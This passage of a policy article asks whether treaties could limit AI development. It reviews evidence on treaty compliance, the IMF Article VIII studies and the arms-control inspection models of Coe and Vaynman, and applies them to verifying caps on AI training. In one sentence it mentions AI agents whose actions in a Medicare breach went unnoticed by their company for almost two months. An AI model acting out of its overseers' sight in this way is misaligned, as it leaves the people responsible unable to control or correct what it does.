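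| Producing ozone-destroying chemicals | Treaty | Yes, in the air | Governments, outside scientists | No single state, for listed chemicals | One year's notice, after four years | Almost complete phase-out |
| Selling AI chips to China | National law | Partly | Exporting governments | No foreign state | Government changes its rule | Loosened, then tightened |
| Using autonomous weapons | General law of war | Rarely | Each army | Any party to the CCW | No specific treaty to leave | Talks on a text of undecided status |
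| Letting AI decide on nuclear use | Political commitment | No | Nobody | Each government, for itself | New policy | No known breach, no real test |
| Attacking another state | UN Charter, custom | Usually | Security Council | Its permanent members | No exit clause | Repeated attacks on nuclear sites |
| Allowing serious harm to other states | Custom | Often only afterwards | No standing body | A state that refuses to go to court | No exit once bound | No ruling on AI |
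| Using AI on the public (Council of Europe) | Treaty, not in force | Partly | National authorities | No penalties to block | Three months' notice | One ratification by late October |

These cases are too few to show which feature caused which result. Strong verification also tends to appear in treaties that the major powers already wanted. Researchers have tried to address both problems by studying many treaties, or many members of one treaty.

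### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a broad review in 2022 under the title "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the work took ten years. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. It considered only treaties between more than two countries. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade, it converted each result into a z-statistic,

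z = estimated effect / standard error

and then combined the results of the 82 better studies. A z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero. It grows with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect, so it is only a rough measure of how much a treaty achieved.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their parties intended. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Two other reviews support the finding on trade and finance. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that the WTO has a positive average effect on trade. Drabek and Iwasaki combine 1,099 estimates from 41 studies and find that investment and trade treaties attract foreign investment.

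Outside trade and finance, enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without enforcement, new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort. Their evidence does not quite support that because, as they acknowledge, researchers may not have studied many of these treaties rigorously enough. The sample also leaves out the two-party agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads a government's report on itself, so its results are poor evidence of what inspectors at a missile base can achieve.

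The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty did not cause the change.

### A dispute over one IMF rule

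Three papers in the *American Political Science Review* show how hard it is to separate these explanations. They concern Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments abroad for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF rarely punishes a breach, partly because members that vote for a penalty could later face one themselves.

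In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure investors, and then comply to protect their reputations. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. After allowing for differences such as economic growth and currency reserves, Simmons found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

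In reply, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared this method to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Any difference between the two groups might come from the patients rather than the treatment. The IMF usually urges a country to accept Article VIII only after it has lifted most of its restrictions. Among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. A government's commitment to open markets could explain both its signature and its later behaviour, but researchers cannot observe that commitment directly. In simplified form,

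willingness to sign = measured factors + u

tendency to restrict = measured factors + effect of signing + v

where u and v stand for everything nobody measured. If governments with a high u tend to have a low v, an ordinary regression wrongly credits the treaty with the difference. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 between the two among signatories. After correcting for it, the article found that signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect from the second year.

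Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen out governments that do not intend to comply and constrain the ones that join. A government that lifts its restrictions so that it can sign is already responding to the treaty. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model applied only to years after a country had signed. It therefore predicted signature perfectly, which makes estimates from this kind of model unreliable. When Simmons and Hopkins set the correlation between u and v to zero in von Stein's model, the estimated effect in the first year rose only from about 10 points to 14. Unmeasured commitment therefore explained little of the gap between the two results. Most of the gap came from other modelling choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

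Simmons and Hopkins then tried to pair each of 66 countries that had signed with a similar country. They searched 1,634 other six-year periods for close matches in past restrictions, openness to foreign capital, trade membership and other measures, and found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, so the effect could be slight or very large.

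Matching removes only measured differences, so it does not fully answer von Stein's objection. But even the lower estimates show some effect soon after a country lifts its restrictions. Signing therefore seems to have made some difference, in a field where investors could punish a breach by taking their money elsewhere. With an AI limit, investors might instead reward a country whose companies broke a cap and took the lead. A later article co-written by Camber Warren found that compliance with Article VIII also depends on shifts to the left or right in a country's government. American policy on AI has likewise changed sharply from one president to the next.

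### When inspections reveal too much

Arms agreements have a further difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay for arms races when a deal would leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient answer, they argue, because a state could remove it by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors might also learn how to attack the state successfully. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, a deal is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies

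τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If inspections reveal less than τ_min, a state gains more by cheating than by complying, and if they reveal more than τ_max, the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. τ_min is higher when a state could cheat quickly or gain a lot by cheating, and τ_max is lower when the weapon is kept near other military secrets. When τ_min is higher than τ_max, no inspection scheme can work.

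Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races. Between the world wars, spies could check limits on battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks were. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him, among other sites, at a time when the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him.

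The negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to limit what inspections would reveal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but did not reveal the design of permitted ones.

These cases fit the theory well, but they are limited evidence because Coe and Vaynman chose them and because a government that does not want a deal can always call inspections a security risk. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) raises the question of whether rivals are willing to negotiate at all. The United States and Russia already know how to inspect each other's missiles, but they have not begun talks on replacing New START.

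The theory also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however much a state could gain by cheating. With perfect detection, a state that cheated would do no better than it would have done without a deal, and both sides would have saved the cost of the race until then. This partly answers the fear that a decisive lead in AI makes any agreement hopeless. However, the model treats arming as purely a cost, whereas companies build AI to make money. Coe and Vaynman note a similar problem with interwar armies, which governments could have made easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but only by giving up the vehicles' economic value. A cap on all large AI training runs would have the same drawback.

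Governments must also be willing to act on what inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States took five years to move from accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty to leaving it, which gives this argument some support.

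### Where AI fits

In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that how bad this trade-off is depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. They rated modern weapons technologies on both scales and found that cooperation is hardest when the uses are hard to tell apart and integration is deep.

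AI as a whole belongs at the difficult end of both scales. Its place on the integration scale is more certain, because banks, hospitals, armies and intelligence services can all use the same models, sometimes in the same data centres. Military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart, since a model that analyses satellite images for farmers could do similar work for an army. Better monitoring devices might make the two uses easier to distinguish.

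How hard an agreement is to check also depends on what it limits. Under a cap on every large training run, inspectors would have to tell those runs from other computing, and power use and network traffic may reveal the difference. They would not have to separate military from civilian work. They would also need access to fewer places, because few companies do such training. A cap on frontier training therefore looks easier to check than a ban on military AI, but this judgment is much less certain because rival states have never tried such inspections. Limits on autonomous weapons remain among the hardest to check, since these weapons can look just like remotely piloted ones.

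Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe equipment used under the INF Treaty that used neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. They point out that no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Measuring only the size of a training run would be simpler and closer to what the missile equipment did.

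Even sharing safety methods can expose secrets. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ding (2024) examined American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. If American and Chinese officials exchange ways of testing AI models, as Bessent expects, they will probably find general principles easier to share than the tests for their most capable systems.

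### Which cases fit the research

The ozone treaty fits the finding on enforcement, because countries that stayed out and ignored its limits faced trade restrictions. It is also an exception to the poor average for environmental treaties. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental outlet Earth.Org, credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-destroying substances. The biological weapons ban also fits, since it had no working enforcement and the Soviet Union ignored it. The chemical weapons ban fits less well, because Assad kept his hidden weapons even though its members suspended Syria's voting rights and American missiles hit Syrian targets.

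New START provided for neither sanctions nor expulsion, yet both sides roughly kept to its limits. Each could have answered a large breach by adding warheads of its own, and this threat did not need to be written into the treaty. The case does not necessarily contradict the finding, because Hoffman and colleagues looked for written penalties. World trade law has such penalties and belongs to the field where treaties have worked best, but the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court. Written enforcement therefore depends on the continued support of the most powerful members.

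The review also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each concession weakens the text. The autonomous weapons talks fit this pattern, since any of the 128 parties can block a decision. It may help for a smaller group to agree on the main rules first, as happened with the ozone treaty, which most members joined later.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains most of the security cases in the table. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers, and chemical inspectors can set their instruments to ignore trade secrets. Negotiators never found an equivalent for biological laboratories that satisfied the United States. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors while under threat of attack also fits the theory, because the inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose targets. The pledges of human control over nuclear weapons look like an exception,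 because nobody can check them. Governments could probably make these pledges anyway because they had to give up very little.

### What no earlier case shares

Critics of the nuclear analogy stress that AI is digital, fast-moving and led by private companies. The other cases share these features only partly or not at all.

Governments successfully regulated the private companies that made CFCs and industrial chemicals, but those governments knew what the factories produced. An AI company may discover a dangerous ability in its model before any official does, or may fail to notice what its agents have done, as OpenAI did for almost two months after the Medicare breach. A government could therefore break an AI treaty without deciding to, or even knowing it.

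Rapid technical progress worsens the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. As algorithms improve, a forbidden training run needs fewer chips and a cheater can finish it sooner. Inspectors would then have to visit smaller sites more often to keep the same chance of detection, and each visit could expose more secrets. An inspection scheme that both sides accepted in one year might be too weak two years later, and a stronger one might be too intrusive to accept.

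A laboratory can grow a new stock of a biological weapon from a single vial, and a trained model is even easier to copy. Inspectors therefore could not verify a model's deletion as they verified the destruction of missiles and nerve agent. They would have a better chance of limiting how widely a government used a hidden copy, because running a large model for many tasks at once still takes large numbers of chips.
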